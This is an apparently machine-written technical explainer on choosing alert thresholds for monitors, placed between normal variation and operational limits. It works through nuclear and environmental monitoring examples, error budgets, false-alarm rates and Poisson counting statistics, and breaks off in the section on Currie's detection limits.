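# Setting alert thresholds between normal variation and an operational limit

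## What an alert threshold must do

An alert threshold is the value at which a monitoring system prompts a person or another system to act. Nuclear plants set thresholds for temperatures and radiation levels, chemical plants for pressures, and drug factories for particle counts in clean rooms. AI developers set them for monitors that score users' requests for signs of misuse, and for monitors that score the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own).

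An alert threshold must sit between a measurement's normal range and its operational limit. If the threshold is too close to the normal range, normal variation will trigger frequent alerts, and if it is too close to the limit, alerts will arrive too late for anyone to act. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), investigators of major incidents in process plants have often cited ineffective alarm systems as a contributing factor.

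### A discharge monitor with two bad thresholds

Suppose a plant releases filtered air through a duct, and a monitor measures the contamination in that air once a minute. In normal operation the readings average 20 units, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 4. The plant's permit forbids any discharge above 60 units. A torn filter would make the reading climb by 2 units a minute. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the example assumes that normal readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and that each is independent of the one before, though many real monitors satisfy neither assumption.

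A threshold of 25 would cause too many false alarms, even though it leaves plenty of room below 60. It is only 1.25 standard deviations above the average, so about 10.6% of normal readings exceed it. With 1,440 readings a day, the control room would get about 152 false alarms a day, or one every nine or ten minutes. No one can investigate at that pace for long, and an alert caused by a torn filter would look the same as the false ones. In a technical report on alarm design, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) warns that nuisance alarms can impair operators' awareness and understanding of abnormal situations and their response to them.

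Now suppose the manager goes to the other extreme and sets the threshold at 59, which is 9.75 standard deviations above the average. Ordinary variation almost never causes a false alarm. When the filter tears, the readings climb from 20 by 2 each minute. After nineteen minutes the monitor reads 58 and raises no alert. A minute later it reads 60, so the operator learns of the fault when the discharge has reached the limit and is still rising. Even a monitor that read continuously would have given only thirty seconds' warning.

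### The terms

The *signal* is the measured quantity that the monitor compares with the threshold, such as a count rate, a temperature, or the suspicion score that an AI monitor gives to a request. It is often a stand-in for the quantity people care about. *Alarm Set Point*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, describes a monitor for airborne radioactivity. The monitor's threshold is a count rate or a concentration, which usually corresponds to a particular concentration in the air averaged over time. Setting this threshold requires calculating how quickly radioactive material builds up on the monitor's collecting surface. The limit and the signal need to be in the same units to be compared.

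The *baseline* is the distribution of the signal when nothing is wrong, including its daily, seasonal and task-related swings. *Applying alarm management* (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) describes a purified-water system that normally holds at 70°C and heats to 85°C every night to sanitise the pipes. Its high-temperature alarm is set at 75°C in normal operation and 95°C during sanitising, and the control system suppresses it while the water heats up and cools down. A fixed 75°C threshold would cause a false alarm every night.

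The *operational limit* is the value that the signal must not exceed. It comes from a law, a design or an analysis of harm, and does not depend on the baseline. If the plant polluted more next year and its readings averaged 30, the permit limit would still be 60.

The *alert threshold* lies below the operational limit, between two bounds. The *lower bound*, derived from the baseline, is the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms to a tolerable number. The *upper bound*, derived from the operational limit, is the highest threshold that still leaves time and margin to act. The values between them form the *usable range*. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the usable range is empty and no threshold meets both requirements.

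*Response time* is the time from when the signal crosses the threshold to when the corrective action takes effect. It includes the time needed to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide what to do, reach the valve and close it. The IEC standard's alarm timeline has similar parts, including an alarm setpoint, an allowable response time and a consequence threshold.

The remaining terms describe how well a threshold performs. The *false alarm rate*, also called the false positive rate, is the share of normal units that raise an alert. The *detection rate* is the share of true events that raise an alert, and true events that don't are misses. The *base rate* is how often true events occur among everything monitored. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are true events.

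These four are easy to confuse, so a numerical example helps. If 100 of 100,000 readings come from periods when something is really wrong, the base rate is 0.1%. If the monitor raises an alert on 90 of those 100, its detection rate is 90%. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also raises an alert on 999 of the 99,900 normal readings. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are then true, so its precision is about 8%. Precision is this low, despite the high detection rate and low false alarm rate, because true events are so rare.

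The *false-alarm budget* is the number or rate of false alarms that responders can tolerate. It depends on how many responders there are and how long each alert takes them, so the false-alarm rate alone is not enough to determine whether a threshold is tolerable.

Finally, the *alarm unit* is the thing on which one alert is counted: a reading, a vehicle, a single action by an AI agent, or the agent's whole task. The false alarm rate depends heavily on this choice. With the threshold at 25, the discharge monitor's rate is 10.6% per reading but about 99.9% per hour, since almost every hour of sixty readings contains at least one above 25. In some settings the smallest unit is impractical. Alford and colleagues note that a factory making thousands of items an hour cannot usually raise an alarm for every defective one, so engineers often base the alarm on statistics from a large sample.

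### Alerts, trips and limits

A diagram in an annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* shows an alarm setting between the range of steady operation and the operational limit. The example is the temperature of the metal cladding around reactor fuel, which operators infer from the temperature of the coolant. The gap below the alarm setting is labelled "margin to enable alarm to be infrequent", and the gap above it is labelled "practical margin to avoid reaching the operational limit". The diagram also shows the delay in the operator's response, during which the temperature keeps rising.

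Above the operational limit is the safety system setting, at which equipment acts automatically. Higher still is the safety limit, beyond which the fuel might release significant amounts of radioactive material.

The IAEA describes four temperature curves in relation to these lines. In the mildest, the temperature reaches the alarm setting and the operator brings it back before it reaches the operational limit. In the second, it passes the operational limit, but the operator corrects it before it reaches the safety system setting. In the third, it reaches that setting and triggers the automatic action. Like the operator's correction, this action takes effect only after a delay, so the safety system setting also needs a margin. The fourth curve shows an accident worse than the plant's designers planned for, in which the temperature may still pass the safety limit.

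An alert prompts someone to act, and it works only if they act in time. A trip is an automatic action, such as shutting a valve or stopping a reactor. A limit is the value that the alert and the trip are meant to keep the equipment from crossing. Under the US rules for nuclear licences, in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, and its operator may not restart it without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission. The same rules require automatic protective devices to correct an abnormal situation before it reaches a safety limit. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the protective action may be manual or automatic, but it must also come before the limit.

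The alert would still be useful even if the owner of the discharge duct fitted a trip that closes it at 55 units. A trip stops the plant, but an operator with enough warning can often fix the problem without a shutdown. The IAEA gives this as a reason for leaving room between the limit for normal operation and the safety system setting.

Industries use the words "alert" and "alarm" differently. Process engineers mostly speak of alarms, which they define strictly. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, an alarm must be audible or visible, be directed at the operator, indicate a malfunction or abnormal condition, and require a timely response. A setting that only writes a line in a log or triggers an automatic adjustment is not an alarm, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped as planned. The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, uses "alert" for lesser notices that may not need a timely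 response, as Alford and colleagues explain. An alert as defined above does need one, and corresponds to what the standard calls an alarm.

### Control limits and specification limits

In manufacturing, a control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the average and a control limit on either side. According to *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the control limits are chosen so that almost all readings fall between them as long as the process has not changed. In the United States, they are usually set three standard deviations from the average. The discharge monitor has an average of 20 units and a standard deviation of 4, so its upper control limit would be 20 + 3 × 4 = 32 units. If normal readings follow a normal distribution, each has a 0.00135 chance of landing above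 that limit, which comes to about two false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

Control limits describe how a process behaves, while specification limits, set by a customer or designer, define how it is allowed to behave. JMP, a statistics-software maker, bases control limits on data and variability, and specification limits on system requirements. According to Quality Magazine, control limits have "no intrinsic relationship to engineering specifications".

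A process can therefore be stable and still unacceptable. If the duct's normal readings averaged 58 units instead of 20, with the same standard deviation of 4, the control limits would run from 46 to 70. Nearly every reading would fall inside them, but almost a third would breach the plant's permit. Conversely, if the readings jumped from 20 to 35 and stayed there, something in the plant would have changed, but the discharge would still be legal.

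### Why the usual shortcuts use half the information

One common rule of thumb sets the threshold three standard deviations above normal, which is 32 units in the example. Another sets it at 80% of the limit, which is 48 units. Both are plausible here. With the torn filter, a threshold of 32 gives about fourteen minutes' warning and a threshold of 48 gives about six.

Either rule can fail when circumstances change. If the permit limit drops from 60 to 34, the first rule still sets the alert at 32, which now gives only one minute of warning. That rule uses only the baseline, so it cannot respond to a new limit, a faster fault or a slower operator. If the limit stays at 60 but normal readings average 40 with a standard deviation of 8, the second rule still sets the alert at 48, and about 16% of normal readings, or some 228 a day, would trigger it. The second rule does use the limit, but it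 takes no account of time. Whether six minutes of warning is enough depends on the response time, which the 80% figure leaves out.

The three-standard-deviation rule does not guarantee a particular false alarm rate. NIST gives the example of a count that averages 0.8, where most readings are zero or one and a few are much higher. A normal reading exceeds the line with a probability of 0.009, when the chart's designer would have intended about 0.001. At one reading a minute, that is thirteen false alarms a day instead of one or two. NIST also calls the customary risk level "purely arbitrary", because it should depend on how much risk of a needless search the managers will accept.

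Definitions used in drug manufacturing differ on whether an alert must be tied to a limit. Under the World Health Organization's definition, reproduced in *Glossary of Terms*, a critical measurement reaches the alert limit when it leaves its normal range, a sign that someone may need to act to keep it from reaching the action limit. The European Union's definition, reproduced in Connect 2 Cleanrooms' *Alert Level*, derives the alert level from trend data and does not tie it to an action limit that the alert should keep the measurement from reaching. That is defensible for its purpose, because this kind of alert calls for scrutiny and follow-up and does not necessarily justify corrective action. When someone must act before the measurement reaches a limit, a threshold based on trend data alone may well be too high to leave enough time.

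### The order of work

Setting a threshold starts with the operational limit, because the limit does not depend on the monitor's recorded data. An engineer establishes the limit, converts it to the signal's units, and then allows for the response time to calculate the threshold's upper bound. An engineer who started with the baseline would be tempted to choose a threshold that produces few alerts and then find reasons why it leaves enough time to respond.

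The second step is to derive the lower bound from a baseline of normal operating records that cover every state the plant passes through. In the third step, the engineer picks a value between the two bounds if the upper bound is higher than the lower one. Otherwise, something other than the threshold has to change. The fourth step is to test the chosen value against both normal operation and real or simulated faults, and to repeat the test when the plant, the monitor or the limit changes.

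Each step needs a written record. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* says a plant's alarm database should include, for each alarm, the reason for it, the consequence of ignoring the deviation, the action the operator should take, the time available and the setpoint. In its *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual (Generic Letter 79-03)* (1979), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the operators of all power reactors to supply the equations and method behind every alarm and trip setting at every point where a plant releases effluent. The discharge duct in the example would be one such point.

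## Working back from the limit to the highest safe threshold

To find the upper bound, an engineer starts from the harm and works down:

1. State the limit in the units of the harm, such as the radiation dose a neighbour receives in a year.
2. Convert it to the units of the signal, such as a count rate.
3. Subtract an allowance for measurement error, because the true value may be higher than the reading.
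4. Subtract the distance the signal could climb before the corrective action takes effect, which is the fastest credible rise multiplied by the response time.

As a formula, with *U* for the upper bound, *L* for the limit in signal units, *E* for the error allowance, *r* for the fastest credible rise and *T* for the response time:

U = L − E − (r × T)

In the discharge example, the permit states the limit in the monitor's units, so *L* is 60. Suppose the monitor may read up to 6 units low, and the owner has fitted a second filter behind the first, so that a tear in one raises the reading by 1 unit a minute instead of 2. If the response takes 15 minutes, the upper bound is 60 − 6 − (1 × 15) = 39. In the worst case, the true discharge is 45 when the monitor reads 39, and it reaches 60 just as the correction takes effect. A threshold of 48, from the 80% rule of thumb, would let the discharge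 reach 69.

The word "credible" matters because an alert can't protect against every fault. If both filters vanished at once, the discharge might pass 60 within a minute, too soon for anyone to respond. The owner would need an automatic shut-off or a stronger filter housing instead. With a 15-minute response, any fault that raises the discharge by more than about 2.3 units a minute would require a threshold below the normal average of 20.

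The formula also assumes that the signal rises at a constant rate. If the discharge doubled every 15 minutes instead, it would have to be no higher than 30 when the alert fired. After the allowance for error, the upper bound on the threshold would be 24.

### Converting the limit

The conversion often depends on quantities that change from day to day. The *Offsite Dose Calculation Manual* for Seabrook Station, a nuclear power plant in New Hampshire, gives a simple example. A loop of slightly radioactive cooling water can leak into the plant's service water. Operators want to know about any leak that would bring the service water to 10⁻⁸ microcuries (a unit of radioactivity) per millilitre, about the lowest concentration they can detect. They monitor how fast the level in the loop's tank changes.

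The concentration in the service water equals the leak rate times the concentration in the loop, divided by the service water flow. With a flow of a million gallons an hour and a loop concentration of 10⁻⁵ microcuries per millilitre, the alarm should be set at a leak rate of 1,000 gallons an hour. If the loop became ten times as radioactive, the alarm would have to drop to 100 gallons an hour, so the threshold needs to be recalculated when the loop concentration changes.

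### What fills the response time

The 15 minutes in the discharge example might consist of one minute for the next reading to arrive, two for the operator to notice the alert, five to diagnose the fault, four to act, and three for contaminated air already in the duct to clear. An engineer who counted only the four minutes of action would set the upper bound at 50, 11 units too high.

**The wait for the next reading** is at most one minute here, since the monitor reads once a minute. For tests of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, it is the interval between tests. Averaging adds to the wait because a ten-minute average lags about five minutes behind a steadily climbing signal. If the signal climbs 1 unit a minute, the average will be about 5 units too low. An on-delay, which holds back the alarm until the signal has stayed above the threshold for a set time, also adds its full length.

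**Noticing** the alarm depends on where the operator is. Alford and colleagues point out that operators may be walking around the plant or working off site, so an alarm that sounds only in the control room may not reach them.

**Diagnosis time** is hard to estimate because a single fault can set off many alarms at nearly the same time. An operator who needs five minutes on a quiet afternoon may need much longer when thirty other alarms are sounding. Alarm designers can save some of this time by attaching the likely cause and recommended response to the alarm.

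**Action** and **the process's own lag** come last. Training can shorten the first but not the second.

### Time available to operators in process plants

ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, dates from 2009. According to Alford and colleagues, it became the basis for the international standard, IEC 62682, in 2014, and ISA then refined IEC 62682 into the current 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) describes how a team reviews a plant's proposed alarms and prioritizes each one that qualifies. One method sets the priority by combining the severity of the consequence with the operator's allowable response time.

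This allowable time, which the IEC standard also shows on its alarm timeline, may be shorter than the operator needs. For the discharge monitor, a threshold of 39 allows the 15 minutes the operator needs, after the deduction for error, but a threshold of 48 allows only 6. Marking the alarm at 48 as urgent might help the operator notice it a minute sooner, but the operator would still need 14 minutes. The designers would have to lower the threshold, shorten the response or use an automatic trip instead.

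### How nuclear plants set trip points

Engineers at nuclear plants use similar arithmetic to set automatic trips, with detailed rules for the error term. ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018) explains in its preface why such rules were necessary. Settings kept drifting past the limits in plants' licences, most often because the margin left too little room for the instrument's accuracy, its surroundings and small variations in calibration. In some cases the setpoint was equal to the limit, leaving no margin.

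The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed that standard, ISA-67.04.01, in the current revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). Plants may use other methods if they can justify them. The reasoning is easier to follow in an earlier draft of the guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014). The NRC received many comments on this draft and never issued it in that form, so it shows what the staff thought at the time rather than current policy.

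When high readings are the dangerous ones, the calculation starts below the safety limit, at the *analytical limit*. The plant's safety analysis shows that the reactor will stay within the safety limit if the protective action starts before the signal passes this value. Engineers subtract the *total loop uncertainty*, the combined error of the whole measuring chain from the sensor to the trip. The result is the *limiting setpoint*, the highest setting that technicians may leave on the instrument. They usually aim for a *nominal setpoint*, which may be lower still.

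For example, if the analytical limit is 90 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the total loop uncertainty is 2.7, the limiting setpoint is 87.3. The engineers might choose a nominal setpoint of 86.

The margin is necessary because nobody can know exactly where an instrument will trip. Tests of the setpoint have their own error, and conditions in an accident may differ from those in the test. The 2018 standard therefore requires each random error estimate to cover 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Because of the confidence requirement, an engineer with fewer measurements must allow for a wider range of error. If errors follow a normal distribution and the engineer knows their true spread, 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average cover 95% of them. With only ten measurements, the engineer needs about 3.4 standard deviations.

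Only half of the remaining 5% of errors matter, because the other half are in the safe direction. The NRC staff concluded in the draft that measurement error would cause a trip past the analytical limit at most 2.5% of the time. Broken equipment and software faults would add to that figure.

Engineers must also allow for delays. The draft's examples include the time a process change takes to reach the sensor and the time a large gate valve takes to close. If the safety analysis already allows for a delay, the engineers should note this and need not subtract it again.

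### Allowable values

Technicians periodically test each channel to find the value at which it trips. The *allowable value* is the closest this trip value can be to the analytical limit while still giving adequate assurance that the channel would trip before the limit is reached. In the example above, it might be 88.

An allowable value detects drift in only one direction. A setpoint that had slipped from 86 to 75 would pass the test, although something might be badly wrong with the instrument. Many older plants also chose their allowable values without a consistent analysis of the expected errors. The NRC's 2021 guide describes judging the channel instead by an *as-found tolerance*, a band on both sides of the expected setting. A result outside the band prompts an immediate evaluation of the channel.

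In the 2014 draft, the staff recommended a tolerance band wide enough to hold 95% of the changes expected from a healthy instrument, so about 5% of tests on healthy instruments would raise a false suspicion. Overestimating the error makes a trip setpoint safer, but it also widens the tolerance band, which can hide a failing instrument.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose a measuring chain has three independent sources of error, of 1.0%, 1.5% and 2.0% of the scale. Plain addition gives 4.5%. The root-sum-of-squares method squares each error, adds the squares and takes the square root:

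√(1.0² + 1.5² + 2.0²) = √7.25 ≈ 2.7%

The second figure is smaller because independent errors seldom all reach their worst values in the same direction. If each error is normally distributed and each percentage covers 95% of cases, the combined error in the dangerous direction exceeds 2.7% about 2.5% of the time and 4.5% about once in 1,900 times.

Root-sum-of-squares is therefore justified only for errors that are independent and either roughly normal or safely enclosed by a normal distribution. Errors with a common cause need plain addition. If a warm room increases both the 1.5% and the 2.0% error in the same direction, an engineer should add them to get 3.5%, then combine that with the 1.0% by root-sum-of-squares to get about 3.6%. A bias also needs plain addition because it always shifts the reading in the same direction. The 6 units in the discharge example could come from a calibration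 error of 4 units and an independent airflow error of 3, which combine to 5, plus a bias of 1 unit from contamination that always sticks to the sampling tube.

Drift is a harder case. The 2021 guide gives the example of a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its scale in six months and goes 24 months between calibrations. Adding the drift over the four six-month periods gives 1.0%, while root-sum-of-squares gives 0.5%. The smaller figure is right only if the drift in each period is independent of the drift in the next, and an ageing component may well keep drifting in the same direction. In the 2014 draft, the NRC staff called for plain addition over time, which seems the sounder choice unless calibration records show that the drifts are independent.

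### How reactors set discharge alarms

Nuclear power plants release small amounts of radioactive gas and water under licence. According to the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, they typically set monitors for airborne releases at the level that would expose someone off site to 500 millirem a year to the whole body or 1,500 to the thyroid, or at a fraction of that level. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose.)

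At Seabrook, the limit for noble gases is also 500 millirem a year to the whole body, at or beyond the site boundary. The monitor on the main vent measures microcuries released per second, so the plant's engineers must account for how far the gas spreads before it reaches anyone and how much dose the mixture delivers. For the whole body, the formula is:

setpoint = 588 × (1 ÷ dose factor of the gas mixture) × the vent's fraction

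The 588 is the 500-millirem limit divided by the dispersion factor and a unit conversion factor. If the mixture delivers twice the dose per unit of radioactivity, the setpoint halves. The engineers make a similar calculation for skin dose and use the lower setpoint. An alert for a laboratory exhaust stack needs the same kind of conversion from limit to setpoint.

These settings leave no explicit margin for response time, which is probably reasonable because the 500 millirem per year is a rate, and a short excursion above it adds little to anyone's yearly dose. At exactly that rate, a person at the boundary would take about 18 days to receive 25 millirem, Seabrook's whole-body limit for the year. The NRC defends the high setting by arguing that separate, much smaller limits restrict the annual dose and that plants need short-term flexibility. The discharge duct's owner cannot make that argument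 because the duct's permit forbids any reading above 60.

### Sharing one limit among several outlets

Seabrook has five routes for radioactive liquid, and all five count towards one concentration limit at the point of discharge. If the engineers set each monitor as though its route could use the whole limit, the plant could discharge up to five times the limit without an alarm. They therefore give each route a fraction of the limit, and the fractions must add up to no more than 1. A total below 1 leaves a margin for uncertain inputs. With fixed shares, however, one route's monitor may trip while the other four routes are idle and the site is well within its limit.

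In Seabrook Station's worked example, a waste tank gets 0.4 of the limit. The tank drains at 150 gallons a minute into a tunnel carrying 412,000 gallons a minute, which dilutes the waste about 2,750 times. The gamma-emitting substances that the monitor detects need diluting only 11 times to meet the limit, so they could be about 250 times as concentrated before exceeding it. The tank's 0.4 share allows 100 times. The plant sets the monitor to stop the release at 100 times the expected concentration. The shut-off is automatic, so it does not wait for an operator to notice and diagnose the problem.

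For two of the other routes, the manual also allows a warning alarm at a chosen fraction of the trip setting, such as 0.25. This approach has the same weakness as the 80% rule.

One monitor at Seabrook detects leaks into the cooling loop. Its alert is set at 1.5 times the background level and its high alarm at twice background, without reference to the discharge limit. Thresholds based on background make sense here because the monitor is meant to detect a change.

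### When cautious assumptions pile up

The main weakness of working back from the limit is that each cautious assumption lowers the upper bound, and together they can push it into the normal range. For the discharge monitor, with the original single filter and its rise of 2 units a minute, the bound would be 60 − 6 − 30 = 24, and about 228 normal readings a day would exceed it. If the engineer also added all the errors directly, for a total of 8, and allowed 20 minutes for the response, the bound would fall to 12. That is below the average reading of 20, so the alarm would sound almost constantly.

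The same thing could happen with Seabrook's waste tank. The flow in the discharge tunnel varies from about 8,800 to 412,000 gallons a minute, depending on what the plant is doing. An engineer who assumed the lowest flow and kept the other numbers would set the trip at about twice the expected concentration instead of 100 times. A warning alarm at a quarter of the trip level would then be below the expected concentration, so it would sound throughout every normal release.

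Each assumption may be sensible on its own. But if four independent quantities each have a one-in-twenty chance of being as bad as the engineer assumed, all four will be that bad at once only one time in 160,000. Guarding against that combination could cause hundreds of false alarms a day, and operators who learn to ignore the alarm would then miss ordinary faults too.

However, bad conditions often arrive together. A fire could tear the filter faster, heat the monitor until it reads low and keep the operator busy elsewhere. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then badly understate the danger. Root-sum-of-squares is also an unsafe way to combine the parts of the response time, because people usually respond quickly but occasionally take far longer, so their response times are not normally distributed. Timing whole responses in realistic drills and using a slow one as *T* is better.

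The degree of caution should also depend on what lies beyond the limit. If the duct has an automatic trip at 55, a late alert usually causes a shutdown rather than a permit breach, so it may be acceptable to assume a slightly less pessimistic response time. NRC staff note that the ISA standard permits less rigorous methods for settings that matter less to safety.

Where the setting protects a safety limit, the NRC staff strongly advised in the 2014 draft against reducing the allowance for error to avoid needless trips. They suggested reducing the error itself through better instruments, more accurate test equipment or more frequent calibration.

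## Measuring normal variation and finding the lowest workable threshold

With its second filter, the discharge monitor can have an alert threshold of at most 39 units. A threshold at or just below 39 is workable only if normal readings seldom get that high. To check this, an engineer needs a baseline, a limit on false alarms, and an estimate of how often the highest normal readings occur. The estimate is the hardest to get because the readings that cause false alarms are rare, and a short record may contain none.

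### Collecting a baseline

The baseline must cover every condition in which the monitor will run. Suppose the duct averages 20 units over the year, but 18 in winter and 22 in summer, with a standard deviation of 3.5 in each season. An engineer who had only winter data and could accept one false alarm in 30 days would set the threshold at about 32. That threshold would cause two or three false alarms a day in summer. A full year of data would support either a single threshold of about 36 or separate thresholds of 32 for winter and 36 for summer. Separate thresholds give more warning in winter, but someone has to switch between them at the right time.

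Operating states also matter. *Automatic alarm setup using extreme value theory*, which used data from the power company EDF Energy, treats operating load as the key parameter for recognising the start of structural failure in nuclear power plants. An engineer should therefore record the plant's state beside each reading, including the load, the age of the filter and any maintenance under way. Without this record, the engineer can't separate readings from different states later.

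Some of the variation comes from outside the plant. Air monitors that look for plutonium also pick up the decay products of radon, a natural radioactive gas whose concentration varies. *Minimum detectable activity and false alarm rate relationships* describes work to document practical alarm settings for these monitors over a range of concentrations of radon and thoron (a form of radon). Natural gamma radiation also varies by location. In most of the United States it lies between about 0.05 and 0.2 microsieverts (a unit of radiation dose) per hour, according to the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety. An alarm with a threshold based on readings from a place at the low end of this range could sound continuously in a place at the high end.

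The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long worked with small baselines because each groundwater sample from a waste site is expensive. In its Unified Guidance on groundwater monitoring, EPA recommends at least 8 to 10 independent background measurements before most statistical tests, and calls even that a temporary minimum. It warns that measurements from five or ten years ago may no longer represent clean water at the site, since droughts change the groundwater and laboratories change their methods.

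The measurements need to be independent as well as numerous. If a laboratory divides one water sample into four and analyses each part, the results show how much the laboratory's method varies but almost nothing about how much the groundwater varies. Sampling the same well too often causes a similar problem. The discharge monitor's 1,440 readings from one Tuesday may be a poor guide to the rest of the year, even if they describe that day very well.

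Pooling data from different sources can also distort the threshold. If some wells naturally contain more of a metal than others, combining their data inflates the standard deviation and raises the alarm level for all of them. The naturally high wells will still cause more false alarms than expected, while real contamination in the low wells goes unnoticed. When wells differ this way, EPA recommends comparing each one with its own history. A steady trend or a seasonal cycle also inflates the standard deviation. An engineer can subtract an estimated seasonal pattern from the data, but must then subtract the same pattern from each new reading before comparing that reading with the threshold.

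### Harmless peaks and past incidents

A short record can miss rare, harmless peaks. If workers clean the duct once a quarter and stir up dust each time, a 30-day baseline has only about a one-in-three chance of including a cleaning. The engineer can extend the baseline or ask the workers to clean the duct while the monitor is recording.

The peak does not have to raise the threshold for the rest of the year. If the cleaning is scheduled, the control system can apply a different threshold while it lasts, as the water system described earlier does during its nightly heating. The operators may also accept the alarm. If they allow one false alarm every 30 days, one a quarter uses about a third of that allowance.

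Past incidents must be left out of the baseline because they make the threshold too high. Suppose the 30-day record includes one day on which an unnoticed leak raised the readings to an average of 40 units. That day supplies only one reading in thirty, but it raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 5.4 and the average from 20 to 20.7. With the same false-alarm budget, the threshold becomes 42.5, which is higher than the average reading during the leak and above the upper bound of 39.

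The safest way to exclude incidents is by cause. The engineer goes through maintenance records, complaints and fault reports, marks when each fault began and when normal operation resumed, and removes the readings in between. A slow fault may have begun well before anyone reported it, so the engineer also looks closely at the readings leading up to the report.

Removing readings merely because they are high is riskier. If an engineer deleted every normal reading more than two standard deviations above the average and recalculated, the threshold would fall from 36.3 to about 35.1, and the expected number of false alarms would more than triple. EPA generally advises against removing an outlier unless there is some sign of an error, such as a recording mistake or an unusual laboratory procedure. But it accepts that removing a very high value of unknown cause may sometimes be wise, because keeping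 it in the baseline could hide real contamination.

EPA also gives a possible example of the harm automatic removal can do. In the 1970s, computer routines apparently discarded several measurements of sharply reduced ozone over Antarctica as outliers, which may have delayed the discovery of the ozone hole by many years. Engineers should therefore keep excluded readings and record the reason for each exclusion, so that someone can recheck them.

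### From a false-alarm budget to a threshold

Suppose the control room can tolerate one false alarm from the discharge monitor every 30 days. The monitor takes 30 × 1,440 = 43,200 readings in that time, so each normal reading may have at most a 1 in 43,200 chance of exceeding the threshold. This chance is called a *tail probability* because it is the share of the distribution in the upper tail, beyond the threshold.

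If the readings follow a normal distribution, a value 4.07 standard deviations above the average has that tail probability. The lower bound is therefore:

20 + 4.07 × 4 = 36.3

The lower bound of 36.3 is below the upper bound of 39, so the threshold can be set anywhere between them. Allowing one false alarm a day instead of one a month would reduce the lower bound to 32.8, and allowing only one a year would increase it to 38.5. That increase is only about 2 units because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks so fast.

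The false-alarm budget is an average, so even if every assumption is correct, about 37% of 30-day periods will have no false alarms and about 26% will have two or more. The calculation also assumes that readings are independent, but real high readings tend to come in groups.

This far into the tail, a small error in the standard deviation greatly changes the number of false alarms. If the true value were 5 instead of 4, a threshold of 36.3 would cause about 24 false alarms in 30 days instead of one. The correct lower bound would be 40.4, which would leave no usable threshold.

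The margin for this error depends on how many measurements the engineer has. EPA's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2015), a chapter from a manual for radiation laboratories first published in 2004, advises at least 20 measurements before treating a standard deviation as well known. With fewer, the engineer should replace the normal multiplier with a larger one from the *t-distribution*, which accounts for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With seven measurements, the multiplier increases from 1.645 to 1.943 for a 5% false alarm rate, and from 4.07 to about 10.4 for a rate of 1 in 43,200. Seven measurements are therefore barely enough for a 5% rate and too few to set a useful threshold with a monthly false-alarm budget.

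### Alarm levels for counts

Many monitors count separate events, such as radioactive decays. If the events occur independently and at a constant average rate, the counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. An average of 16 counts therefore implies a standard deviation of 4, which an engineer can calculate without a long series of measurements.

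The Health Physics Society worked through such a case for someone carrying a pocket Geiger counter near the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. The expected background was 16 counts in 30 seconds. An alarm set three standard deviations higher would sound at 16 + 3 × 4 = 28 counts, or about 0.93 counts per second. Assuming a normal distribution, the society estimated one to two false alarms per thousand readings. The display updates every three seconds, so a thousand readings take 50 minutes.

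The exact Poisson calculation gives a higher figure. The chance of more than 28 counts when the average is 16 is about 2.2 per thousand. If the instrument also raises an alarm at exactly 28, the figure is 4.1 per thousand. The normal estimate is too low because a Poisson distribution has a longer tail on the high side, and the discrepancy grows as the alarm level rises:

| Alarm when the count exceeds | Standard deviations above 16 | False alarms per million, normal estimate | False alarms per million, exact Poisson |
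|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3 | 1,350 | 2,190 |
| 32 | 4 | 32 | 131 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.29 | 5.0 |

At three standard deviations, the normal estimate may be good enough for a hand-held survey. But for a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 in 43,200, it puts the alarm level at 32.3 counts, which would produce five to six times as many false alarms as permitted. By the exact calculation, the alarm should sound only above 35 counts. ISO's *Capability of detection* (2025) uses normal approximations for Poisson measurements and includes an annex on their accuracy.

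Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts. The Health Physics Society lists several reasons, including how the surveyor holds and moves the instrument, how close it is to surfaces, its electronics, and changes in the natural background. If these increased the standard deviation from 4 counts to 5, an alarm at 28 would be only 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Even the normal distribution would then predict about eight false alarms per thousand readings. The society suggests raising the alarm in such cases to five Poisson standard deviations above the average, or 36 counts. An engineer can check for extra variation by comparing the variance of the baseline counts with their average. If the variance is clearly larger, a threshold based on the Poisson distribution will be too low.

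### Currie's two limits

A threshold that keeps false alarms rare may still miss a real signal. In 1968 the American chemist Lloyd Currie published a paper separating two questions that laboratories had often confused: whether a result shows that something is present, and how much must be present for the laboratory to expect to find it. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* recounts that Currie applied eight common definitions of "detection limit" to the same radioactivity measurement and got results that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

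The answer to the first question is the *decision threshold*, which Currie called the critical level. Suppose a technician counts a sample for 30 seconds, then counts a blank (a sample known to be clean) for 30 seconds, and subtracts the second count from the first. Let *B* be the average background count. If the sample is also clean, each count has a variance of *B*, so the difference has a variance of 2*B* and a standard deviation of √(2*B*). The difference averages zero, and in a normal distribution only 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. For a 5% false alarm rate, the decision threshold is therefore:

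decision threshold = 1.645 × √(2B) = 2.33√B

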